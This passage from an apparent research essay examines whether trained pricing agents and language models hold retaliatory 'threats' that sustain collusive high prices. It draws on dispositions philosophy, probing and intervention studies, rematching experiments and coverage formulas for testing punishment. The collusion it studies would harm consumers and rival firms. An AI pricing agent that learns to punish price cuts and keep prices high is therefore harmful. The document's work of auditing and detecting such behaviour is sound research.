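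Probing is the simplest method. Researchers record the network's activations for many inputs and train a classifier to predict some fact from those activations, such as whether the partner has just defected. If the classifier succeeds, the activations carry that information. This success is unsurprising when the input already contains the fact, and the network may not use the information.

Changing a network's activations can test whether the network uses the information they encode. Chalmers describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network that plays the board game Othello. A probe could read the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probe read a white piece where there was a black one, the network's moves changed to suit the position the probe now read. The equivalent test for a threat would leave a defection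 in the network's input but change the network's internal record of it to cooperation. If the network then stopped retaliating, that would show that its retaliation depends on the record.

A third method translates the whole network into a finite-state machine. The machine has a few states, each with an action, and the partner's move determines the next state. Grim needs only two states. It starts in a cooperating state, stays there until the partner defects, and then moves permanently to a defecting state. An auditor could see the threat in the machine's transitions without waiting for a defection.

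Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, shows that a policy can be read from the weights of very small networks. Crayton gave a DeepSeek language model the 1,218 weights of recurrent networks, which carry information from round to round, and asked which machine each one implemented. The networks included versions of grim and tit-for-tat. In 62 of 66 replies, the machine agreed with the network on every sequence of opponent moves up to length ten. This included all 18 replies about networks that had learned their rule by gradient descent, the usual way of training a network. However, Crayton had produced the networks from known machines and could check the replies against them, whereas nobody knows in advance which machine an agent has learned by playing for profit.

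A machine can also be found without examining the network's internals, by testing what the network would do after chosen sequences of moves. Crayton's own search recovered all eight of its test machines from 256 such tests when given the number of states. A machine found this way compactly summarizes the network's counterfactual behavior but is not evidence about what produces that behavior.

Even a correct machine can be misread. A punishing state is a threat only if a deviation would lead to it, but the trained sixteen-state machine described in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) never used two of its states. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, warn that reducing a machine to its smallest equivalent form can merge states that differ in meaning. This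 is a serious limitation for the mechanistic view, because two policies that punish for different reasons could have the same diagram.

### Internal evidence about retaliation so far

Recent studies of language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma are relevant to this question but don't answer it, and some of their evidence concerns only behaviour. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) separates how much an agent's cooperation depends on its partner's last move (reciprocity) from how much it depends on its own last move (persistence). Persistence was stronger in all five models tested, and reciprocity was negative in one of them, Qwen.

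An agent can hold a threat even if its measured reciprocity is weak. The measure compares how often the agent cooperates after its partner cooperated with how often it cooperates after its partner defected, averaging over the agent's own last move. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates half the time in both cases, so its reciprocity is zero, but it always punishes a defection that follows mutual cooperation.

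*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports probes and interventions on Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer language model. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos wrote 100 prompts for the game. In half of them both players had defected throughout, and in the other half the opponent had always cooperated. A probe distinguished the two kinds of history perfectly at every layer, which they consider trivial because the histories were so uniform. The model favoured defection on all 100 prompts, so there was no conditional response for the probe result to explain.

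They replaced one component of the activations at layer 22 with a series of fixed values, and the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 0.925. This component controls whether the model cooperates, but there is no sign that it records what the opponent did. They also tested the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier text. Disabling the five heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed the probability of cooperating by only 0.041, compared with 0.220 when they disabled every head in one layer. The late shift towards cooperation inside the network disappeared when "Circle" and "Square" replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" in the prompts.

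Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, looked for ideas of punishment directly in a model's activations. They ran 250 games between a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and five kinds of scripted opponent, and estimated which words the activations at an intermediate layer made most likely. Words such as "punish" and "retaliate" were often among the top 20 candidates. In 70.6 per cent of rounds, they were among the top 20 but never appeared in the model's written reasoning.

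Much of this seems to concern punishment by the opponent rather than a hidden threat by the model. In one round against tit-for-tat, the model wrote that the opponent might be "trying to punish me". The punishment words appeared in 70 per cent of the segments of its reasoning against tit-for-tat and 68 per cent against grim, compared with 59 per cent against an opponent that always cooperated. They were most frequent, at 74 per cent, against an opponent that moved at random and so punished nobody. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube removed sentences from the model's written reasoning to see what depended on them, but they did not alter its activations. Their readings therefore show that information about punishment is present, but not that it produces retaliation.

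None of these studies changes a reliably retaliating network's internal record of the partner's deviation to check whether the retaliation stops. Tran and Yu's agents trained against the cheater would be good candidates, since they are small, their weights are available and they match a forced cut almost every time. Their markets already come in pairs, one with the cut and one without, so an experimenter could copy the activations at the rival's last price from the market without the cut into the market with it, and see whether the agent went back to its high price. Doing the same with the activations for an unrelated number, such as the reference price, would help show whether the agent responds to its rival or to any price it has just read.

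## Whether the threat belongs to the policy, the deployed system or the pair

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also split up their trained pairs and gave the frozen agents new partners. Most of the high prices disappeared. They conclude that deterrence would be a property of an agent, whereas "what training built here is a property only the pair has". If they are right, looking for a threat in either policy alone is a mistake.

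Philosophers call the thing that has a disposition its bearer. The bearer of a threat might be the policy alone, meaning a lookup table or a network's weights. It might be the deployed system, which is the policy plus whatever the firm runs with it, such as a prompt, a memory of past prices or a price filter. Or it might be the pair of policies that trained together. The answer affects what a competition authority should expect when a firm rewrites a prompt or a new rival enters the market.

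### Duplicates and keys

Lewis assumed in his verdict on the sorcerer's glass that exact internal duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, which would make dispositions intrinsic. This principle is easy to apply to software, because an engineer can copy a table exactly. If one copy gives a price of 1.54 when its own last price was 1.78 and its rival's was 1.61, every other copy does too, whoever the rival is.

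The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argues that some dispositions are extrinsic, so exact duplicates can differ in them. A key has the power to open a particular door. If someone replaces the lock, the key loses that power, though the key itself hasn't changed. Weight is another of her examples, since the same body presses less hard on a scale on the Moon.

A defender of Lewis can correctly reply that the key still has the power to open any lock of a certain shape, but this is a different power from the one it lost. Similarly, a policy's disposition to charge 1.54 after prices of 1.78 and 1.61 is intrinsic, but its disposition to punish its partner for deviating is extrinsic. A price of 1.61 is a deviation only if the partner had settled on some other price, and whether a price of 1.54 hurts the partner depends on demand and the partner's costs.

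The three claims about threats depend on different things. Once we state the history and the deviation as particular prices, whether an agent would respond depends on that agent alone. Whether its response makes deviating unprofitable also depends on the partner and the market. Whether the partner cooperates because of the threat depends mostly on the partner.

### Whether software can have dispositions at all

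In *Is There a Metaphysically Robust Distinction Between Natural and Artificial Dispositions?*, Giannotti argues that if natural dispositions are real properties, artificial ones are too. He compares an electron's disposition to repel other electrons with the dispositions of autopilots and face-recognition systems. He considers eight features that might separate the two kinds, including being intrinsic and being fundamental, and argues that none of them does. If he is right, the fact that people designed a program is no reason to say that it has dispositions only figuratively.

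Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, also accept that software has dispositions, but they distinguish two kinds. A glass is fragile without any practice, whereas a dog learns to sit on command through feedback and may lose the ability through disuse. They compare rule-based programs to the glass, because the rules stay the same regardless of feedback. Reinforcement learning systems are closer to the dog, because they acquire their abilities through feedback. By these criteria, a pricing agent resembles the dog while it is learning, but once its policy is frozen it resembles the glass, because it can no longer lose a punishment through disuse.

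### The policy and its prompt

Giannotti describes an electronic lock that opens a door when it reads your card. An exact duplicate of the lock, connected to a list that omits your card, would not open for you. This suggests that the lock's disposition is extrinsic. Giannotti offers three replies: the disposition may belong to the whole system, including the list and the door; a duplicate that didn't open for you might not be a perfect duplicate; and some natural dispositions may be extrinsic too.

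Language models make the second reply hard to defend. Qwen3-8B punished a price cut when its prompt told it to, but not under an ordinary prompt. The weights were the same in both cases, so an imperfect copy cannot explain the difference. We can say either that the weights are disposed to punish when given a certain prompt, or that the system containing that prompt is. The second description is more useful to a rival, who faces the system as the firm runs it. By the same reasoning, a system with a filter that blocks low prices is not disposed to punish, even if its weights alone would be.

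Some responses survive changes to the rest of the system. Tran and Yu lowered the sampling temperature, which makes a language model choose its most likely words more often. Their main pairs kept their prices, and the agents trained against the cheater still matched a cut in full. When all amounts of money were ten times as large, the agents in the first of these pairs still matched a cut wherever they had kept their high price, and the cut lost money. Whether a cut is profitable is more sensitive to such changes. In one run, a 10 per cent cut that had narrowly lost money became profitable at the lower temperature.

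Enlarging the bearer of a disposition has a drawback, because any disposition becomes intrinsic if we include enough of the surroundings. Giannotti adds the door to the lock, and we could add the partner to the system in the same way. One reason not to is that the partner is the one being threatened. Two firms together could threaten a third, but a threat against one of them has to come from the other.

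### Trained agents with new partners

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners and let them keep learning. They measured profit gain, which is the share of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit that the agents captured. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Because the agents kept learning, this design mixes what they brought from training with what they learned from the new partner.

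Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested agents with partners they had not trained with. They used 20 prices and eight levels of production cost, and trained 250 pairs at each level. They then paired one agent from each of two training runs that differed only in their random numbers, started play at random prices and kept learning off. Average profits fell to about the Nash level and stayed there when play continued until it settled.

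Lopes de Moraes and De Losso randomly matched their own agents 2,000 times, also with learning off, and averaged the long-run price over all 225 starting states.

| Study | Learning after rematching | Measure | With training partner | With new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | On | Profit gain | 85% | About 20%, then a partial recovery |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Off | Profit gain | 70–87% | About 0 |
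| Eschenbaum and colleagues | On, without random exploration | Profit gain | 70–87% | Above 0 at first, fairly high once play settles |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Off | Price index | 0.669 | 0.134 |

The price index can be low even when the new partner is similar to the old one. When two of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's original pairs had settled on the same price, matching an agent from one with an agent from the other still gave a price index of only 0.138. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting, in which each policy has adapted to the particular partner it trained with. Two pairs can reach the same price but respond differently to departures from it.

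*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a similar failure between trained Q-learning agents and a language model. Two language models had met the criterion for sustained high prices after 195 rounds on average. The mixed pairs never met it within 1,000 rounds, in ten runs with the Q-learning agent frozen and ten with it still learning. The language model tried to establish high prices, but the Q-learning agent did not respond. The runs with continued learning may have been too short, given how long Calvano and colleagues' agents needed to recover.

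### Why a failed rematch does not rule out a threat

All these experiments measure whether new partners reach high prices. They do not measure whether either agent would punish a deviation from a price it had settled on. Two agents that both hold threats can easily fail to cooperate.

Suppose two pricing policies are versions of grim. The first charges 1.78 if both firms charged 1.78 in the previous period, and the Nash price otherwise. The second does the same with 1.82. If each starts at its own high price against a copy of itself, it charges that price for ever, and the price index is 0.68 for the first policy and 0.77 for the second. If the two policies play each other, starting at 1.78 and 1.82, each one's price counts as a departure under the other policy, so both charge the Nash price from then on. Their price index falls to 0, lower than that of the rematched Q-learning agents, although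 both policies hold a textbook threat.

The matchings between pairs with the same price do not settle this, because two grim policies that agree on a price cooperate only if they start at that price. From any of the other 224 states they go to the Nash price, so an average over all starting states would be close to 0 even for a grim policy matched with its own copy. The trained Q-learning pairs, by contrast, return to high prices from almost everywhere when matched with their original partners. Rematching shows that this ability to return depends on the pair, but returning to a high price is a separate matter from punishing a departure from it.

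The way a lookup table works also limits how much a new partner can change. Suppose that both firms in two separate pairs had settled on 1.78. Every one of the four tables then answers two prices of 1.78 with 1.78. If we match an agent from one pair with an agent from the other and start them at that price, they will stay there. (Eschenbaum and colleagues describe mixed pairs that could not reach the price both original pairs had charged, which is hard to explain unless the original outcomes differed slightly.)

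If one of the new partners is forced to cut its price to 1.61, the other agent's next price must be the one it would have charged after the same cut by its original partner, because its table receives the same two numbers. In nearly all of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's original pairs, the other agent responded to such a cut by lowering its own price. The new partner's table can make a difference only from the following period onwards. The immediate response therefore belongs to the agent, even if the rest of the price war depends on both agents.

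Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness, which is useful for describing a response like this. Strength is how likely the disposition is to appear in the right conditions, and robustness is how wide a range of conditions can bring it out. A dog that always sits for its master but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition that is not very robust. Kasirzadeh and McGeer add that the kind of robustness we need depends on our purposes. We may call the dog well trained if only its master has to manage it.

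A Q-learning agent can hold a threat that is strong against its training partner but does not work reliably against others. The agent observes only prices, so it cannot recognise its partner and would respond the same way to any rival that produced the same prices. Such a threat may be all that matters to a firm that has faced the same frozen rival since training, but it is much less useful for predicting what the agent would do to a new entrant.

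### A mixed pair with one enforcer

Tran and Yu's experiments with copies were already a kind of rematching, because the agents had trained against scripted rivals. They also put an agent trained against the cheater in the same market as one trained against the copying rival. Both firms charged twice their cost, with a price index of 1.17. Tran and Yu then forced each of them in turn to cut its price by 10 per cent:

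| Firm forced to cut | Other firm's response per unit of cut | Result for the deviator, in multiples of one period's Nash profit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the copying rival | 1.00, lasting about five periods | Loses 0.49 |
| Trained against the cheater | 0.00 | Gains 0.40 |

The pair is the same in both rows, so a property of the pair as a whole cannot explain why only one of the cuts brings punishment. The threat belongs to the agent trained against the cheater, which holds it against a partner it never met in training.

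This result comes from a single pairing under favourable conditions. Both agents had learned to charge the same round multiple of cost, so they had a common price to defend as soon as they met. A policy that copies its rival's last price can also respond at many price levels, while a Q-learning table may have unrelated entries for neighbouring prices. The result shows that a threat can survive a change of partner, but gives no reason to expect most learned threats to do so.

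### High prices that survive without a threat

High prices can also survive rematching when neither agent can threaten the other. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained agents that observed only their own last price, so they could not punish a rival or treat a new one differently. In markets with higher production costs, these agents still reached high profits, and their results were almost identical with new partners.

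In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) trained pairs of Q-learning agents that observed only their own last price, in a version of the pricing game with five prices and stronger competition. Across 100 simulations, prices and profits were closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level. He then forced one agent to undercut the other for one period. The rival could not observe the cut and kept its price, but the agent that had made the cut charged an even lower price for the next few periods before raising it again. It earned more during the cut and less afterwards, a pattern that can keep high prices stable.

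Courthoud calls this self-punishment. When an agent tries undercutting during training, it must then choose a price in the state where its own last price was low. The highest-valued price in its table for that state is lower still, which reduces its profit, so the estimated value of undercutting stays low. If the agent experimented again in the next period and repeated the first cut, it could discover that the rival does nothing. But late in training it rarely experiments in two consecutive periods. If it experiments in one period in a thousand, it does so twice in a row about once in a million periods.

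Courthoud argues that this behaviour fits Harrington's definition of collusion. But neither agent holds a conditional threat, since neither would respond if its partner deviated. When Courthoud froze one agent and retrained the other from scratch, the retrained agent found a more profitable strategy at its rival's expense.

A forced-deviation test that measures only whether a price cut loses money could count self-punishment as a threat. The usual test on Q-learning agents has the same weakness, because the deviating agent returns to its own policy after the cut. Its losses may then come partly from the rival's response and partly from its own low prices.

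### An experiment to separate the two readings

To find out what an agent does by itself, an experimenter could replace its partner with a script. The script would charge the partner's usual price (or repeat its usual cycle), cut the price once, and return to the usual price in the next period. Any later loss could come only from the tested agent. The cut would be profitable against one of Courthoud's agents but would lose money against grim. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published their trained tables, so anyone could run this test on all 2,048 agents without further training.

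If the cut lost money against the original partner but made money when the script made it, the pair's joint play would have caused the loss, which would support Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's reading. If the cut still lost money when the script made it, the agent would hold an effective threat against the cut, whether or not it could cooperate with anyone else.

A second version would measure the range of starting prices from which the agent punishes a cut. The script would hold a different price until the agent's own price settled. With a frozen table of this kind, that takes at most 15 periods, because only the agent's own last price can still vary. The experimenter would then cut the script's price in one copy of the market and leave it unchanged in another. The threat would be tuned to the old partner's behaviour if the agent punished cuts only from that partner's price, but the agent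 could take it to new partners if it punished cuts from many settled prices.

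## How many kinds of deviation must bring punishment

A forced-deviation test shows how a policy responds to one deviation after one history, such as a cut from 1.78 to 1.61 after a long run of stable prices. People who say that a policy holds a threat usually mean that it would also punish a cut to 1.66, or the same cut a hundred periods later. The simple conditional analysis leaves open how many such deviations the policy must punish.

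### A suitable proportion of cases

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, object to using a single precise test to decide whether something has a disposition such as fragility. Some philosophers propose such a test, replacing "if someone dropped it" with an exact height, surface and density of air. But a sturdy object can have an Achilles' heel. A concrete block might survive almost any fall but shatter if it lands on one corner at just the right angle and force, and if the test happens to describe that fall, the block counts as fragile. A crystal glass might survive exactly one kind of fall and still be fragile, yet a test that describes that fall would count it as not fragile.

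A lookup table can easily respond to one price cut differently from all the others. Suppose a policy ignores every cut except one to 1.61, where a leftover entry from early training makes it charge 1.54. A test using only that cut would detect a threat in this policy, but would detect none in a policy that punished every other cut.

Manley and Wasserman propose counting cases instead:

A thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs.

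The block breaks in very few falls and the glass in nearly all of them, so the proposal is right about both. It also allows for degrees, since one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a greater proportion of cases, whereas a single conditional is either true or false. The proportion need not be a majority. In one of their examples, Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening, though he would do so on only about a third of evenings.

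Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, accepts the main idea but finds a difficulty with chance. On the usual account, a thing "would" break in a certain kind of fall only if it breaks in all the most similar situations of that kind. An object with a 99 per cent chance of breaking in any fall is plainly fragile, yet on this account the proportion of kinds of fall in which it would break is zero. Vetter instead treats each case as a complete course of events, including how chance turns out, so the object breaks in 99 per cent of cases.

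The same approach suits language models, which sample their words at random. With Tran and Yu's shared random seeds, each test is nearly a single complete case, so an experimenter can count how many cases bring punishment.

Vetter also asks what the proportion must be suitable for. A fragile glass might break in 70 per cent of the cases where someone drops it but in fewer than 1 per cent of all situations, since it spends most of its time in a cupboard. If the required proportion can lie anywhere in between, the proposal is not very informative. She prefers to leave out the stimulus and count how often a thing would break across all situations. In her later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one thing is more disposed to break than another if it would break in more cases, and a thing is disposed to break without qualification if it would break in a large enough proportion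 of them.

A definition of a conditional threat has to specify a stimulus, unlike a definition of talkativeness, since talkative people need no particular prompting. A policy that always defects hurts its partner in more situations than grim trigger does, but it holds no conditional threat, because the partner cannot avoid the harm by cooperating.

### A formula for coverage

For a policy, the proposal becomes a weighted average over pairs of a history *h* and a deviation *d*:

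coverage = Σ *w*(*h*, *d*) × *P*(*h*, *d*).

Here *P*(*h*, *d*) is the probability that the policy punishes deviation *d* after history *h*. For a frozen table, this probability is 0 or 1. The weights *w*(*h*, *d*) add up to 1 and reflect how much each pair of history and deviation matters.

Whether a policy counts as holding a conditional threat can depend on how the deviations are weighted. Suppose two firms charge 1.78, and one firm's policy ignores small price cuts and responds to larger ones by charging 1.54. The table gives the rival's profit from each of four cuts in the period when the rival makes it, followed by three ways to weight the cuts.

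| Rival cuts to | Rival's gain that period | Firm's next price | Equal weights | Weights in proportion to gain | Each cut twice as likely as the next larger one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74 | 0.012 | 1.78 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 1.70 | 0.022 | 1.78 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 1.62 | 0.032 | 1.54 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 1.54 | 0.027 | 1.54 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Coverage | | | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

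If a threat had to cover more than half of the cases, this policy would hold one when we weight the cuts by their gain, but not when we weight small cuts most heavily. Weighting by gain suits a rival that seeks the largest immediate gain, and weighting small cuts most heavily suits a rival that makes small mistakes. A rival that could read the table would cut to 1.70 and keep the gain of 0.022. All the weight for that rival belongs on this one unpunished cut, so coverage is zero.

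An important difference between threats and fragility is that a rival has a reason to search for a deviation that goes unpunished. Nobody searches for the one angle at which a dropped crystal glass survives, so the existence of such an angle hardly affects how we should handle the glass.

Coverage also gives the same score, 0.5, to a policy that always punishes half of the possible cuts and a policy that punishes every cut half the time. The difference matters to such a rival because only the first policy leaves it a cut that is certain to go unpunished.

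The current formula tests whether the policy would punish a deviation. To test whether deviating would be unprofitable, we can replace *P* with the probability that the deviation loses money. The two figures can differ widely.

### How much a tester can check

The pricing game has 15 prices, so a rival can deviate from a settled price of 1.78 for one period by choosing any of nine lower prices or five higher ones. Over *k* periods it can choose among 15ᵏ price sequences, and all but one are deviations. There are 224 deviations over two periods, 759,374 over five and about 577 billion over ten. A computer can still find the most profitable deviation against a frozen table without trying every sequence, because the table has only 225 states.

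No such shortcut exists for a language model. Tran and Yu's prompts listed the last eight periods, so even with only 15 prices there would be 15¹⁶, or about 6.6 billion billion, full histories of the two firms' prices. A firm could also reword the prompt or add to it without limit, and it then becomes unclear what a proportion of cases means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about Manley and Wasserman's proposal, most infinite sets of cases have the same size, so comparing them requires some further standard. A tester has to supply that standard by specifying how likely each kind of prompt is.

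Once the tester has chosen the weights, random sampling makes the number of cases unimportant. Let *f* be the weighted share of cases in which the policy fails to punish. If the tester draws *n* cases independently, with probabilities equal to the weights, the chance that every one of them brings punishment is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the tester rejects any value of *f* that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

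(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1 per cent.

The bound holds whether there are a thousand cases or infinitely many. But 1 per cent of the five-period deviations is almost 7,600 sequences, any of which might be profitable, so the bound is much less reassuring when a rival chooses its deviation than when it deviates at random.

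The 3/*n* limit on the failure rate also depends on the cases in use coming from the range that the tester sampled. If some cases are up to ten times as common in use as they were in the tests, the failure rate could be ten times as high, or 30/*n*. If the tests left out a kind of case, such as a different prompt, the results set no limit on how often the policy fails in such cases.

Repeated tests also do not count as independent if they are nearly identical. Tran and Yu therefore treat each training run, rather than each forced cut, as one observation when they assess a training method. When they trained agents against the cheater with proximal policy optimisation, another common reinforcement learning method, all three runs produced a pair that made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable. The approximation is too crude for *n* = 3, but the exact equation gives *f* = 0.63, so three successes out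 of three are compatible with a method that fails in 63 per cent of its runs.

### Small cuts and large cuts

The agents that Tran and Yu trained against the cheater show that a policy can respond to a wide range of cuts but make only some of them unprofitable. In the first run, both copies charged 2 and matched a rival's cut whatever its size. Tran and Yu forced cuts of four sizes and added up the deviator's profits over nine periods, this time with the discount factor of 0.9 used in training. The middle columns of the table are calculated from the demand formula, assuming that the deviator returns to 2 after its cut and faces one period of matching. All amounts are multiples of one period's Nash profit.

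| Size of cut | Gain in the period of the cut | Loss in the next period from a full match | Measured result over nine periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.08 | Gains 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.21 | Gains 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.43 | Loses 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.85 | Loses 1.22 |

Matching hurts the deviator in every row, so with equal weights the policy punishes all four cuts. But it makes only half of them unprofitable. The small cuts are profitable because the copies charge more than the monopoly price of 1.925. If both firms ended up at 1.90 after a 5 per cent cut, each would earn 0.337 instead of 0.333. To discourage such a cut, a firm would have to do more than match it.

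The pattern was similar in the other runs that held a high price. A cut of 20 per cent lost money in all seven, by between 0.56 and 1.37. A cut of 10 per cent was close to breaking even. It lost money in three runs and made money in four in these repeat tests. In the main tests, with a discount factor of 0.95, it had lost money in four.

Pairs trained in other ways punished different ranges of deviation. In the first pair trained with proximal policy optimisation, even a 2 per cent cut lost a little money. One pair trained from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from another family, ignored a 2 per cent cut but responded to larger ones with a lasting drop in price. It usually responded the same way to a 10 per cent rise, so that lost money too. A tester who forced only a 10 per cent cut would reach the same verdict on all three pairs.

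### A price war forced into training

Deviations differ in more than the size of the price cut. Tran and Yu's four runs with price wars forced into training also show how far a learned punishment extends to other histories. They gave the forced wars credit for later profits as if the agents had chosen them. For the first 70 to 90 rounds of training, the agents rarely started wars themselves. By the end, wars made up 30 to 58 per cent of the responses they chose themselves. In the first run, the cheater undercut the agent 2.4 times per session, compared with 6.8 times without forced wars.

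In training, the cheater always cut from the monopoly price, not from 2, and sessions were much shorter than in the copies' later play. To separate the effects of these differences, Tran and Yu held both copies at either the monopoly price or 2, for either two or fifty periods, and then forced a 20 per cent cut.

| Training run | Monopoly price, early | Monopoly price, late | Price of 2, early | Price of 2, late |
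|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | War | War | Match | Match |
| Second | War | War | War | War |
| Third | War | Match | War | Match |
| Fourth | War | Weaker war | Match | Match |

With equal weights, the copies in the first, third and fourth runs start a war in half of the situations, but not all in the same half. In the first and fourth runs, their response depends on the price from which the rival cut, and in the third, on how early in the session the cut came. If all the weight goes on the situation in which the copies spend most of their time, a price of 2 late in a session, coverage is 1 in the second run and 0 in the others. Only in the second run did the copies also start a war over a 10 per cent cut from the price where they had settled.

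The third run shows how the 3/*n* bound can mislead. A tester who forced 300 cuts of 20 per cent in the opening periods might well record 300 wars and put the failure rate below about 1 per cent. That bound would be correct for the opening periods but would not apply to period 51.

Two control experiments suggest that the agents had learned to respond to cheating. When Tran and Yu forced the low price at moments when the rival had not cheated, the agent learned to charge it without provocation, but answered only 2 per cent of cheats with a war. When they forced wars after cheats but left those wars out of the training update, the agent did not learn to start wars. The runs differed in how the agents generalised. This was also true of a larger model, Qwen3-4B, which learned the war in all three of its runs, but in only one run did it start a war over a 10 per cent cut from its settled prices.

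Punishing more kinds of departure has a drawback, because the policy will also punish more accidents. In one of 40 sessions of the second run, the copies' prices drifted apart in the first few periods, which set off a price war that ended with both firms pricing at cost.

### Scores for a model's tendencies

The problem of weights also arises when researchers measure an AI model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. They usually present many situations and report how often the model shows the behaviour. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that such a score depends on the benchmark's mixture of situations.

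They estimate a property of the model separately from the properties of the situations. A model has a position θ on a scale, such as risk aversion, and each test question has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. Before rescaling, the probability of a correct answer is

σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and *a* sets how sharply the probability falls outside the limits. For example, when the choice is between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500, a very cautious model and a reckless one both miss the best average payoff. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to shift the tendencies of six families of language models, and found that positions estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on others.

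A scale like this might work for cuts of different sizes, if larger cuts provoke more policies. It would be less useful for comparing the first and third forced-war runs, which respond to different features of the situation. Giving each run a single position on the scale would not show which feature it responds to, unless the limits of the questions already reflected that.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness and competitiveness but not retaliation, with ten contexts for each. One language model wrote the questions with intended limits, and another judged the limits without seeing the intended ones. The two agreed exactly on 30.5 per cent of the questions and to within one level at both ends on 83.2 per cent. Even for short written scenes, then, it is hard to settle how much of a tendency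 is appropriate. The tested model also chooses among described actions, which is weaker evidence of a threat than its response to a price cut in a running market.

### Narrow threats and weak ones

Whether a threat that covers few deviations counts as weak depends partly on how we count dispositions. Most metaphysicians accept multi-track dispositions, which pair many stimuli with many responses. An electron's charge, for example, disposes it to experience different forces at different distances from another charge. E. J. Lowe denies that dispositions can be multi-track. On his view, a readiness to punish 5 per cent cuts and a readiness to punish 20 per cent cuts would be two threats, and a policy with only the second would hold fewer threats rather than a weaker one.

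The electron's responses seem to belong together because one law connects them, and we can apply the same test to a policy. In the first cheater-trained run, the policy copies its rival's last price, and this rule connects its responses to price cuts of every size. It makes sense to call this a single threat that is weak against small cuts.

In the forced-war runs, by contrast, the third run's policy punishes severely within its range. A 20 per cent cut in period 3 cost the deviator more than three and a half periods' Nash profit, from either starting price. This narrow threat differs from the first run's, which extends to late cuts but only from the monopoly price. "Would start a price war if undercut early in the session" describes the third run's policy better than any coverage figure. It is also more useful to a rival, who could wait until prices had settled, cut by 10 per cent and come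 out ahead.

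## Whether the threat deters or deviation is simply never tried

A policy may punish every deviation that a tester tries and still leave its partner with a profitable deviation. The partner may also cooperate for reasons unrelated to the punishment, for example because it stopped trying anything else long ago.

### Counting the cost of a defection

Tit-for-tat answers every defection, but with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.6, its answer is too weak against some of them. Its partner has these options, among others:

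- Cooperating for ever earns 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5.
- Defecting for ever earns 5 + 0.6 × 1/(1 − 0.6) = 6.5.
- Defecting once and then cooperating earns 5 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.36 × 7.5 = 7.7.

A partner that defects once gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, when it cooperates and tit-for-tat defects. At a discount factor of 0.6, that loss counts for only 1.8, less than the gain. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns even more, 5/(1 − 0.36) = 7.81, which is the most any strategy can earn here. Above a discount factor of 2/3, always cooperating earns more than any of these deviations.

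A forced-deviation test can miss a profitable defection because the tested policy chooses its own moves afterwards. Suppose grim is playing tit-for-tat and an experimenter forces grim to defect once. Grim's own policy then makes it defect forever, and tit-for-tat copies it, so grim earns 6.5 instead of the 7.5 it would have earned by continuing to cooperate. The experimenter concludes that defecting is unprofitable, but grim would have earned 7.7 if it had returned to cooperation immediately after the forced defection.

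Play between two win-stay, lose-shift players can look like effective punishment when it isn't. After one forced defection, both players defect for a round and then cooperate again. On a graph, researchers often read this drop and return as punishment. But with these payoffs the defector still gains 2 − 2δ, which is positive for every discount factor δ below 1.

Some pricing algorithms learn win-stay, lose-shift. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, trained Q-learning agents in a market where 60 customers buy from the cheapest firm, at any price up to 4. Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common rule in two-firm markets. In its usual form, a firm charges 4 if both firms charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous period, and 1 otherwise. The 100 best-performing two-firm agents had all learned this form. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found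 that Q-learning agents also learned win-stay, lose-shift in the prisoner's dilemma when each trained with one fixed partner. When partners changed during training within larger groups, grim became common instead.

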